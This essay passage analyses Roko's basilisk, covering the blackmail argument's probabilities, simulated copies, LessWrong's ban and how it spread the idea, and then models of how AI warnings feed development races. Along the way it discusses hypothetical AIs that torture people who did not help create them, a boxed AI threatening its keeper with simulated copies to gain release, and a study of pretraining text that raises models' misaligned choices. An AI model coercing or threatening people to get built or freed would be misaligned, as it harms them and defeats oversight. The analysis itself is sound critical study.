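If A and B are equally likely, the two threats cancel and Alice saves 10 by not complying. But if A is 0.1 percentage points more likely than B, she is better off by 990 if she complies. With these numbers, complying is worthwhile if A is more likely by more than one part in 100,000. If the harm were a thousand times greater, a difference of more than one part in 100 million would be enough.

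RationalWiki is right that Alice has no reason to consider one AI "much likelier than another", but its argument needs the chances to be almost exactly equal. AIs that don't care what Alice did, which may be most of them, don't help the argument either, because they make both A and B less likely without changing how likely A is relative to B.

### Rules for discounting tiny chances

If the balance isn't exact, Alice needs some other reason to ignore the sum. The simplest rule is to treat any chance below, say, one in a million as zero. Under that rule, she could ignore both A and B. But the cut-off is arbitrary, and a person who faced 1,000 separate dangers, each with a chance of one in 10 million, would ignore them all, even though together they add up to a risk of about one in 10,000.

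Another approach is to cap how bad any outcome can count as being. If Alice's cap is one billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of harm adds an expected loss of only 1, so she keeps her 10. But she must then treat all harms beyond the cap as equally bad, so she would give up nothing to make the worst harm a thousand times milder if the result still exceeded the cap.

A third rule makes the probability fall as the stakes rise. Robin Hanson suggested it in reply to Yudkowsky's original post about the mugging. We should be suspicious, he argued, of any claim that one person can affect a vast number of others, since very few people can be in such a position. If the chance of being able to affect 10⁵⁰ lives is about one in 10⁵⁰, the expected number of lives is about one, and a larger claim doesn't raise it because the probability falls in proportion. Yudkowsky objected that someone who followed this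 rule would have to reject such a claim despite overwhelming evidence for it.

Hanson's rule works well against Roko's figure of 10⁵⁰ lives, and so against the AI's supposed motive for punishing donors, but less well against the punishment itself, because Alice's choice would hurt only Alice.

RationalWiki mainly objects that the argument needs a long chain of assumptions. If there were ten, each with a one in ten chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all ten being true would be one in 10 billion. People tend to miss this because added detail makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. This is the best reason to think that the chance is very small, but it doesn't settle how much weight a very small chance deserves, because whoever tells the story can always make the harm large enough to offset it.

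### Whether the threat makes the AI likelier

A and B may also not be equally likely. In *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals (proper one)*, a LessWrong discussion of whether rival AIs defeat acausal blackmail, one commenter objects that AI "isn't pulled randomly out of mindspace", the range of all possible minds. People will build it for reasons, and A gives them one, since they are safer if they help, while B gives them a reason to stay away. If this makes A even slightly more likely to exist, the table shows that the difference could be decisive.

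This is the best reply to the many-gods objection, and it has no equivalent in Pascal's case, since nobody builds God. But A's threat matters to Alice only if A would carry it out, and A may have less reason to do so than B. A threatens punishment to get itself built, and carrying out the threat no longer serves that purpose once A exists. If B is like AM or Roth's basilisk, it punishes people because it hates them, so it has no reason to stop. Suppose fear makes people twice as likely to build A as B, but only one A in ten would follow through, whereas every B would. B's punishment is then five times as likely as A's, and complying is the more dangerous choice.

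A's advantage also depends on people giving in. If they refuse, the threat does nothing to bring A about. If they react like Gerard's mob with pitchforks, the threat makes A less likely. People who fear A also have a reason to build the kind of AI Yudkowsky described, which would undo the effects of blackmail. Fear of A could therefore make A either more or less likely.

The reply is strongest if frightened people write the punishment into A's program themselves, because they expect someone else to do it and want to be on the right side. A would then punish refusers and need no further reason. But each of these people fears only what the others might do, and if none of them writes the punishment in, there is nothing to fear. They would also have to believe that others would rather build a machine for torturing people than leave the torture out.

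The asymmetry is therefore still possible, but nobody knows whether it favours A or B, and this ignorance doesn't prove that the two cancel. Someone who insisted on maximising expected value would still have to act on her best guess, and changing that guess by one part in 100,000 could reverse her decision. Alice has good reason not to stake her income on such a fragile calculation, particularly when anyone could exploit her willingness to do so by making up another AI.

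### Whether the punishment reaches Alice

The calculation also assumes that Alice is the one who suffers. This assumption holds in Roko's central paragraph because he was writing about donors who would still be alive after the AI arrived, but his argument then requires superintelligence to arrive within their lifetimes.

The popular version, in which the AI punishes a simulation of someone long dead, avoids that limit by adding other assumptions. One is that a perfect copy of Alice is Alice. Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind. He thinks a mind is a pattern of information that could run on different hardware, and that if two instances of your mind exist, both are you and neither is the original. RationalWiki traces the idea to the Extropians, a mailing list he frequented in the 1990s.

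Commenters on *The Hour I First Believed* disagreed about whether you should care what happens to a simulated copy of yourself. One, a neuroscience doctoral student, reasoned that a mind must consist of information and that information can be copied, so caring about a copy is about as justified as caring about your future self. Another replied that you will become your future self but will never experience what a copy does. On that view, you have no selfish reason to fear for a copy.

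RationalWiki goes too far in concluding that the argument becomes meaningless for people who don't think a copy of them would be them. It also quotes an example by Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, in which an AI called Egbert will torture puppies unless a man called Tom buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. The threat can move Tom because he cares about puppies, even though he doesn't think he is one. Alice might care about a copy of herself in the same way.

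A different assumption is that Alice may already be the copy. *The Hour I First Believed* separates this from the question of whether a copy is the same person as the original. In Armstrong's example, a boxed AI threatens its keeper with a million copies of him. The keeper has a selfish reason to worry even if he thinks each copy is a separate person, because he is probably one of the copies.

Those odds apply only if the AI exists and has made the copies, both of which are doubtful in Alice's case. *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (Prinz, 2013) suggests that a superintelligence might simulate many versions of the past to understand history, or just for fun, and that we cannot know whether we live in one. But an AI interested in history would have no reason to punish people for not donating, so this possibility makes it more likely that Alice is simulated, but not much more likely that she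 will suffer for refusing. If she is simulated, her donation is too and cannot help create anything, so her choice matters only if the real Alice makes the same one.

Either assumption also requires an accurate copy. RationalWiki objects that an AI could not reconstruct a dead person without an enormous amount of data that no longer exists, and that recovering it would mean reversing entropy, the tendency of physical systems to become more disordered. Letters, photographs and donation records would narrow down what Alice was like, but many different minds could have left the same records. Some LessWrong users took the possibility of being reconstructed seriously enough to discuss erasing the evidence of their lives. An AI could get around the missing data by simulating every mind that fits the records. One of them might match Alice exactly, but the AI would also have to simulate and punish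 a huge number of people who never lived, so carrying out the threat would take far more computation.

Roko's central threat used none of these assumptions. He came closest to the identity view in his lottery scheme, where a donor gets credit for what another version of her does in another branch of the universe.

### The basilisk as implicit religion

Many of these ideas have religious counterparts, including judgement after death, resurrection and a hell for people who heard the message and ignored it. The anthropologist Beth Singler announced a conference paper on the resemblance in *Don't Read This Post* (2016), and the paper became the article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. The article examines what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments and how LessWrong reacted to it. Singler interprets people's expectations of a superintelligence with its own aims as implicit religion,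 which means religious patterns in beliefs or practices that people regard as secular.

In *Redux*, an article about the basilisk in The Last Word on Nothing, she calls the resemblance interesting because an "explicitly secular community" was adopting religious ideas. LessWrong's users were openly atheist and hoped to perfect human rationality, which they contrasted with religion.

Singler's reading helps explain why the story is easy to remember and why it could frighten people who did not believe in hell. It may also explain some mistakes in the retellings. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Bensinger attributes the mistaken belief that Roko was asking for donations partly to the temptation to reduce strange ideas to the nearest religious trope. But an argument can resemble a religious one and still be sound, so the likeness to Pascal's wager counts against Roko's argument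 only where the two share a flaw. One shared flaw is that Pascal overlooks rival gods and Roko overlooks rival AIs.

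## The ban on discussion and how it spread the idea

Most LessWrong users rejected Roko's argument as soon as they read it, and they might have forgotten it within weeks. According to RationalWiki, people often posted far-fetched extensions of the site's favourite ideas, and other users voted them down and moved on. Roko's argument became famous largely because of how Yudkowsky reacted.

### Yudkowsky's comment and the deletion

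Yudkowsky replied soon after Roko published the post, calling him an idiot and telling readers, in capital letters, not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail them. He wrote that such thinking was the only thing that could give an AI a motive to carry out its threat.

Bob has a reason to punish people only if they can model him accurately, so on this view it is safest not to try. But Yudkowsky added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to try would know the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself. So by his own account, the post was unlikely to give an AI the motive he was worried about.

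He also wanted to spare people "horrible nightmares". According to RationalWiki, he deleted the post and the whole discussion below it within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He considered this reason enough to delete it even if everything in the post was false, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to stop discussing the topic and warned that he would remove any further comments about it.

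The ban lasted until October 2015, a little over five years. Moderators occasionally swept the site for discussions of the basilisk and left pages full of "comment deleted" markers, while users tried to discuss it without naming it. One user tried to end the censorship by blackmail, threatening to email right-wing bloggers whenever a moderator deleted a post. The emails were meant to help get a harmful regulation passed, which would make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. LessWrong's users took the threat seriously, but Yudkowsky did not give in.

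### His later explanation

In 2014, Yudkowsky explained on Reddit that he had reacted so strongly because he was shocked by what Roko had done. In his account, Roko believed he had found an idea that would cause future AIs to torture anyone who thought of it, and promptly posted it on the public internet. Yudkowsky compared this to the story "BLIT", in which villains spray-paint a mind-erasing image on walls. The criticism is fair even if Roko's argument is unsound, because Roko thought the idea might work and so, by his own standards, should have kept it to himself.

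Yudkowsky wrote that he never thought Roko's scenario was correct, because an AI that followed CEV obviously wouldn't torture people. But he saw the scenario as one of a large class, and feared that some unknown variant might survive the objections. He also thought that none of these variants could benefit anyone, so he considered any chance of harm enough reason not to spread them, regardless of how likely the argument was to be true.

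Yudkowsky's comments from 2010 only partly support this account. In the deletion notice, he called the post's claims "hopefully" false and gave a reason for removing it that didn't depend on their being true. But "hopefully" is weaker than "obviously", and his first comment was written as if Roko had been clever enough to come up with "a genuinely dangerous thought". He may have had the unknown variants in mind both times, but readers in 2010 could not have known that. He later conceded that he should have made clear that his anger didn't mean he agreed with Roko.

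The post probably had some potential benefit, too. If Roko was right about CEV, the people who hoped to build an AI around it needed to know. Yudkowsky dismissed the part about CEV as a red herring, but others could hardly check that judgement after he deleted the post.

### The critics' case

Critics made two main complaints about the ban. The first was that it made Yudkowsky and his readers look as though they believed the argument. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor said the idea was so horrible that Yudkowsky had to censor it, and told readers, "Yes they really do believe that." According to LessWrong's entry, the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments.

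The other complaint was that the ban suppressed the rebuttals too. According to RationalWiki, the deleted discussions were mostly full of counterarguments, so people who were seriously worried had much less access to the material most likely to reassure them. RationalWiki's editors began getting emails from distressed LessWrong readers and wrote a separate article on the basilisk partly to help them.

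Yudkowsky's refusal to explain himself made this worse. He started an uncensored discussion on Reddit about two and a half years after Roko's post, but according to RationalWiki, he kept calling his opponents' arguments flawed without saying why. In 2014 he described some of the obstacles to the basilisk working, but reluctantly, because he thought experts should never discuss an information hazard, even to explain why it doesn't work. That policy protects people if someone could use the explanation to repair the argument, but it also leaves frightened readers with only his word that they are safe.

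Bensinger, who defended LessWrong against its critics, largely accepted both complaints. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, he put much of the blame for the myth on the site's moderation, because the ban had given users little chance to say what they thought. He also argued that Yudkowsky's approach made no sense whether or not the argument was dangerous. If someone might have been able to repair the argument, Yudkowsky should not have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If no one could, banning the topic was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

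### From a deleted post to a common reference

The idea did not spread widely at first. RationalWiki reports that the name "Roko's basilisk" began to trend on Google only in late 2012, more than two years after the deletion. For several years, RationalWiki's account was the main source on the affair. Its editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's AI project, when in fact he was criticising it.

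On 15 June 2014, a user of the community site MetaFilter posted RationalWiki's account under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*. The post included the passage about LessWrong users who wanted to erase the evidence of their lives.

The magazine Slate brought the story to a much larger audience the next month with David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky censored the idea because he thought it was dangerous in itself, which is close to the explanation Yudkowsky gave on Reddit. Auerbach did not claim that Yudkowsky expected the basilisk to exist. But he also wrote that at least some LessWrong members accepted all the argument's premises. Bensinger objected that Auerbach never showed how many members, if any, believed the argument.

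In November 2014, the webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment and mentioned the basilisk in its hover text. In *Todays xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the strip, users noted that anyone who looked up the term would find RationalWiki's page first. One said Yudkowsky was in no position to complain, since he had censored the topic on his own site for years. Another suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI.

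Yudkowsky responded to the strip with a long comment on xkcd's Reddit forum. The comment attacked RationalWiki, which the strip had not mentioned. The forum's moderators deleted the comment for being antagonistic, and LessWrong users were soon sharing a link to a saved copy. The moderators later restored an edited version.

By the time LessWrong lifted its ban in 2015, the idea had moved into popular culture. That year the musician Grimes included a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". According to The Conversation, Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, looked it up and found she had already used it. He contacted her, and they began a relationship that introduced the basilisk to followers of celebrity news.

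Others heard about the basilisk from an episode of the TV series *Silicon Valley*. In *La extraña teoría/dilema/experimento mental del Basilisco de Roko*, a post on the Spanish blog Microsiervos, Alvy (2018) describes looking it up as soon as the episode ended. The blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) calls it "basically a meme used to mock LW, or tech geeks more broadly".

Roko's Basilisk is still a common reference in 2026. In February, Shapira (2026) introduced Roko as "the man behind Roko's Basilisk" in *Q&A*, a livestream about the dangers of AI. In September, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* used the thought experiment to criticise AI developers who warn that their technology could kill everyone. It used the popular version of the argument, in which the sensible response is to help build the AI.

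The ban probably caused much of the early interest, because it turned a weak argument into a story about forbidden knowledge. This is an example of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The idea also spread because it had a memorable name and a simple plot, and because people enjoy daring each other to look at something supposedly harmful. After 2014, journalists and screenwriters could pass it on without caring whether LessWrong had ever banned it.

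### How many readers it harmed

The person whose nightmares Roko mentioned was worried before he published his post, so the case shows that the idea could cause distress but not that the post did. Yudkowsky's deletion notice is the best evidence about the post, because he wrote it within hours. But he did not say how many readers the post had harmed or how badly, and he was defending an unpopular decision. The emails to RationalWiki suggest that some people were still distressed later, although its editors gave no numbers either.

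Gwern, a LessWrong user, reported, "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously." He added that outsiders claimed to know exactly who was affected without knowing any such people. This is one user's impression, and frightened people might have kept quiet on a site that deleted any mention of the subject. But LessWrong's entry points out that the outside reports of widespread belief cited no evidence except the moderation.

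The only figures come from a 2016 survey that asked current and former LessWrong users whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk.

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Had felt anxious about it | 142 | 8.8% |
| Had felt anxious, but as a person who worries about everything | 189 | 11.8% |
| Had never felt anxious about it | 1,275 | 79.4% |

About one respondent in five had therefore felt some anxiety. RationalWiki, which reports the results, acknowledges that the respondents chose to take part and so may not be typical. The question also covered everything from a moment's unease to months of fear, so many people might answer yes even if only a few had ever taken the threat seriously. The survey is thus compatible with Gwern's impression.

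People's anxiety about the idea is also poor evidence that they believed it. RationalWiki describes people who became severely distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. Some others did take it seriously, including Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of the institute, who wrote in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously".

The evidence suggests that a small number of people suffered distress and that many more felt a little uneasy. Nobody can say how much distress or unease the ban prevented. It kept some LessWrong users from coming across the idea, but it also hid the replies from those who had already read the post.

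### What to do about a dangerous idea

LessWrong's entry draws on Nick Bostrom's paper "Information Hazards", in which he wrote, "In many cases, the best response is no response". He meant carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. In Roko's case, Yudkowsky could have left the post alone while other users criticised it and voted it down. If he thought it was too dangerous to leave up, he could have asked Roko privately to remove it.

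A commenter on Bensinger's post said that anyone willing to read enough biochemistry textbooks can learn how to make nerve gas, but hardly anyone does because the material is so tedious. A dramatic public ban removes the protection that inattention provides, because it shows people which material is worth reading.

Another commenter pointed out that we hear about censorship only when it fails. Perhaps it works 99 percent of the time, and the basilisk is a rare exception. The commenter cited a Reddit technology forum where a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone noticed. LessWrong's moderators had little chance of going unnoticed, because many users had already seen Roko's post and the deletions were visible.

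Even a method that nearly always works can be a bad choice if its failures are large enough. Suppose 100 people have read a post, and 1,000 in total would read it if the moderators left it alone. If they delete it, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody else reads it and a 1 percent chance that a scandal over the deletion brings the total to a million. Deleting the post leads to about 10,100 readers on average, roughly ten times as many as leaving it alone.

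These numbers are invented, and they count every reader equally. Most people who heard about the basilisk from a comic or a television show shared few of Roko's assumptions, so they were much less likely to be frightened than the LessWrong users who read his post in 2010. Even if the ban had multiplied the audience a thousandfold, distress would have grown by a much smaller factor.

LessWrong's entry warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. Unlike most information hazards, the basilisk frightened people who thought it might be true, so a good rebuttal could help them. By contrast, instructions for making nerve gas are dangerous because they are accurate, and no counterargument would make them safer.

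## How a public warning could speed up the development it warns of

A warning that AI could kill everyone could lead people to build that AI, even though it contains no instructions for doing so and is therefore less directly hazardous than a recipe for nerve gas. In Roko's argument, Alice helps to create Bob because she fears what he would do to her if she refused. Similarly, if she expects a rival company or country to build a powerful AI first, she may build one herself because she fears what the rival would do with it, or fears that the rival would lose control of it.

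This version works by ordinary cause and effect. The rivals exist today, Alice can follow their announcements, and they can react to what she does.

Refusal can remove a blackmailer's reason to threaten Alice, but it achieves less against a rival company, which wants to win whether or not she is afraid of it and may win more easily if she drops out.

In both cases, a belief can help make itself true. If each company expects the others to build a dangerous AI, each has a reason to build one, and they all turn out right. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a country should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most intellectual work. According to the paper, this view assumes, among other things, that someone else is already racing or soon will be. Otherwise, the country has no urgent need to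 race.

### How warnings could add to a race

A warning could speed up development in several ways, and they don't all depend on people believing it.

The simplest way a warning can do this is by creating an attention hazard, the risk that drawing attention to a danger leads others to pursue it. This can happen even if the information is already public. Someone choosing among hundreds of possible projects learns a lot when experts announce which one frightens them most. Warnings can also attract people who want to make AI safe. Some take jobs at the companies building it, and more than once such people have started new companies to build it themselves.

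Warnings can also make AI seem more worth building. Saying that an AI could take over the world implies that it would be extremely powerful, and an investor can accept that without expecting a takeover. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), an editorial in *Nature*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. A sincere warning could have the same effect, so the effect alone doesn't show whether companies issue warnings for that purpose.

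Distrust can lead people to build a technology even if they would prefer that nobody built it. The more dangerous they think it is, the less they want to leave it to someone careless or malicious. A researcher who considers the leading company reckless may start a competitor, and the leading company may consider her reckless too.

Governments can distrust each other in the same way, and they have more money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay warning that the free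 world's survival was at stake and calling for a trillion-dollar construction programme. He then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

The same article finds little evidence that China's government is racing towards AGI. The government's main national AI plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the government has not tried to centralise the country's computing power. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but their companies invest far less than their American competitors. Transformer therefore warns that the story of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A 2019 article from the Washington think tank CNAS also argued that the perception of a race would prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems.

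However, much of this rhetoric warns about China rather than AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, but the administration he serves still wants to win the AI race. Governments can evidently race to develop AI without believing any warning about superintelligence.

The effect of race talk is also hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry it describes. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguish the risks of a race narrative from those of an actual race, and worry that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. But they write that the rhetoric reflects real changes, as companies compete for a small pool of researchers and countries announce their ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two sources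 are not independent.

### Inevitability and hyperstition

Warnings can also make dangerous AI seem inevitable. In the 1990s, a group around the philosopher Nick Land coined the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that becomes real because people act on it. In a bank run, for example, a false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make depositors withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. The anonymous web page that asked readers to spread the basilisk so that it would be more likely to exist was an attempt at hyperstition, if it was meant seriously.

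Believing that the AI is inevitable would weaken Roko's argument. If Bob will exist whatever Alice does, her money makes no difference, and he has no reason to threaten her for it. But the same belief strengthens the motive to race. A company that believes someone will build the AI anyway thinks that holding back would prevent nothing, so it may as well build the AI itself, either to profit or to make sure it is done carefully.

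People sometimes use the word "hyperstition" for a different claim, that text about hostile AI makes the models trained on it behave worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training fairly small language models from scratch and asking them to choose between a safe and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the training text, raised this to 51 percent, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent. Filtering out most text about AI lowered it to 31 percent. The documents about misbehaving AIs made no difference on questions about situations they did not cover, and the increase disappeared after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.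 The experiment does not show whether such text leads anyone to build a dangerous model sooner.

### A simple contest

We can combine some of these effects in a standard economic model called a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals put effort into winning a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate anything about AI.

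Let *V* be the value of the prize, *n* the number of rivals and *c* the cost of a unit of effort. A rival that spends effort *x* when total effort is *T* can expect to gain

*V* × *x*/*T* − *c* × *x*.

A little extra effort raises its chance of winning by (*T* − *x*)/*T*² per unit. It therefore keeps adding effort until the value of that extra chance equals the cost:

*V*(*T* − *x*)/*T*² = *c*.

If the rivals are identical, each supplies an equal share of the total, so *x* is *T*/*n*. Substituting this gives

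*T* = *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n* × *c*).

When a unit of effort costs 1, total effort is simply *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

| Value of the prize | Rivals | Cost per unit of effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 75 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 150 |
| 200 | 4 | 3 | 50 |

Suppose a warning convinces people that the prize is worth 200 instead of 100, and two more companies join the original two. Total effort triples from 50 to 150. The larger prize matters more than the new rivals, because adding companies can never raise total effort above the value of the prize, while there is no limit to how valuable people might think the prize is.

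In the last row, the same warning also leads to regulation that triples the cost of each unit of effort. Total effort falls back to 50, so the warning doesn't speed up development, and stricter rules would reduce effort further. Legal liability could have a similar effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which well-designed liability deters companies from deploying unsafe AI.

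In the model, whether a warning backfires depends on how much it raises the perceived prize and the number of rivals, compared with the cost of competing. Timing also matters, because investors can react to a frightening claim within days, while legislation usually takes years.

### Why fear alone may slow no one

Now suppose the contest also carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, whoever wins, and that each rival would lose 1,000 if it happened. Each rival's expected gain falls by 100 whether it works hard, works a little or drops out, so the possible loss doesn't affect its choice. Total effort stays at 150, and would still be 150 if each rival would lose a million.

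A disaster would presumably also destroy the prize, which reduces effort somewhat. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, a prize of 200 is worth only 180, and total effort falls from 150 to 135. The chance of disaster would have to be two in three to bring effort back to 50.

Fear has little effect here because each rival expects the others to continue and thinks its own restraint would change nothing. Suppose instead that every unit of effort added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and that each rival would lose 2,000 in a disaster. If we ignore the loss of the prize, a rival would then lose 3 for each unit of effort instead of 1, because the expected harm adds 2 to the effort itself. Total effort would fall from 150 to 50, and the chance of disaster from 15 percent to 5 percent.

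A company that believes its rivals would make up for any effort it withheld will ignore this harm. A sense of inevitability is therefore especially damaging, because it removes the only reason fear gives a company to slow down. Even a company that does count the harm counts only its own share. Each unit of effort imposes an expected harm of 8 on the four companies together, but the company making the effort counts only 2. The example gives no weight to harm to people outside the contest.

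A binding agreement could slow the rivals even if they weren't afraid. If all four halve their effort in the original contest, each still has a one in four chance of winning the prize of 200, and each expects to gain about 31 after subtracting its effort, instead of 12.5. But if the other three keep to the agreement, the fourth could raise its effort from about 19 to about 50 and expect to gain about 44. Each rival therefore has an incentive to cheat, so someone has to monitor them and penalise anyone who breaks the agreement.

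### Racing to the Precipice

The contest model is about how hard rivals try to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead examines how much safety those rivals would sacrifice. Armstrong is the LessWrong contributor who wrote about the baron and the countess.

In their model, each team has a level of capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety is 0.8, the AI has an 80 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

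Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e* on average. But if the team wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, and with *n* equal teams it wins one time in *n*. These effects balance when

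*s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*),

or when the team is completely safe, if the formula gives more than 1. The model uses other formulas when teams know their own capability or everyone's. With *μ* set to 2 and enmity to 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
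| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when teams know only their own capability and differences in capability matter a great deal. If *μ* is 10, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

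Disaster also becomes more likely when the teams know everyone's capability. The leading team can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close second forces it to take risks. A team that doesn't know anyone's capability has no particular rival to worry about. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard and write that the teams would be "better off not knowing".

Judging by this model, warnings are usually harmful if they draw in more teams or make the teams more hostile to each other. For five teams that know nothing about capability, reducing the enmity between them from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 60 percent to 20 percent.

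The finding about information is only about capabilities. The teams in the model already know that cutting safety is dangerous, and the danger grows when they learn how capable they and their rivals are. Rivals get this kind of information when a company announces how powerful its latest system is, but not when a scientist explains how such a system could go wrong. Her explanation might make teams more careful if they had underestimated the risk. The model also contains no dates, so we can learn more from it about how recklessly teams would build AI than about how soon.

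### When fear can slow a race

In newer models, companies can change course over time, and fear is more useful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

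The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the more advanced firm eventually pauses to let safety research or its rival catch up. At intermediate levels, either racing or pausing can be stable. The leader's restraint matters here because it directly reduces the danger to both firms, whereas in the simple contest nothing a rival did could prevent the disaster.

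So a warning could stop the race if it convinced the people in charge of both firms that the risk was high. If they concluded that the risk was only moderate, whether they raced would depend on what each firm expected the other to do.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses an earlier model, in which firms can stop but never restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, so trust is central. The paper gives an example from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

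In one version of this model, each firm learns of the other's decisions after a delay and suspects that the other may be a firm that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even though two reasonable firms would have preferred to stop together. A warning that the technology could kill everyone therefore gives both firms a reason to stop, but a warning that a competitor will never stop can take that reason away. Many public warnings contain both messages.

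These models also qualify Armstrong and colleagues' finding about information. In their model, each team chooses its safety once, so it can use information about its rivals only to judge how much risk it must take to win. Firms that can respond to each other need to know whether a rival has really slowed down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that secrecy would also make it harder for firms to hold back.

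In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) gives illustrative figures for how much faster rivals would develop AI. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable.

| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
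|---|---|---|
| Two racing companies | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing companies | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies, arriving early matters half as much | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three companies, arriving early matters twice as much | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

When three companies race, each does so because it hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early and counts only a third of the danger it creates. To accept another month's delay, each needs a reduction in risk 33 times as large as it would need under a common rule. So a warning that convinced companies the first to arrive would gain lasting dominance could speed them up considerably, even if it also convinced them the technology was dangerous.

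Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. With Gan's main figures, a small slowdown by one company would not change the others' speed, and a large one would slow them only a little. He notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six large technology companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. It therefore does not slow the race in his model.

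Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then set the importance of arriving early so that three racing companies would use as much computing power for research as he had assumed. None of these figures is a forecast. The model shows how these factors might interact, but it is not evidence that real companies respond this strongly to the prize. That evidence has to come from how people have reacted to actual warnings.

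### The Einstein–Szilard letter

In the best-known case of fear of a rival helping to start a weapons programme, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939, which he had prepared with the physicist Leo Szilard. Einstein wrote that recent work on uranium could conceivably lead to extremely powerful bombs, though this was far from certain. A single bomb carried by boat, he wrote, might destroy a whole port (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He ended by reporting that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American work (Einstein, 1939).

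Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, waited until he could read him the letter in person, on 11 October. Sachs added his own comments about the danger of this research in German hands (Library of Congress, 2020). According to the Nuclear Museum, Roosevelt summed up the point as making sure "the Nazis don't blow us up". Eight days later, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had set up a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

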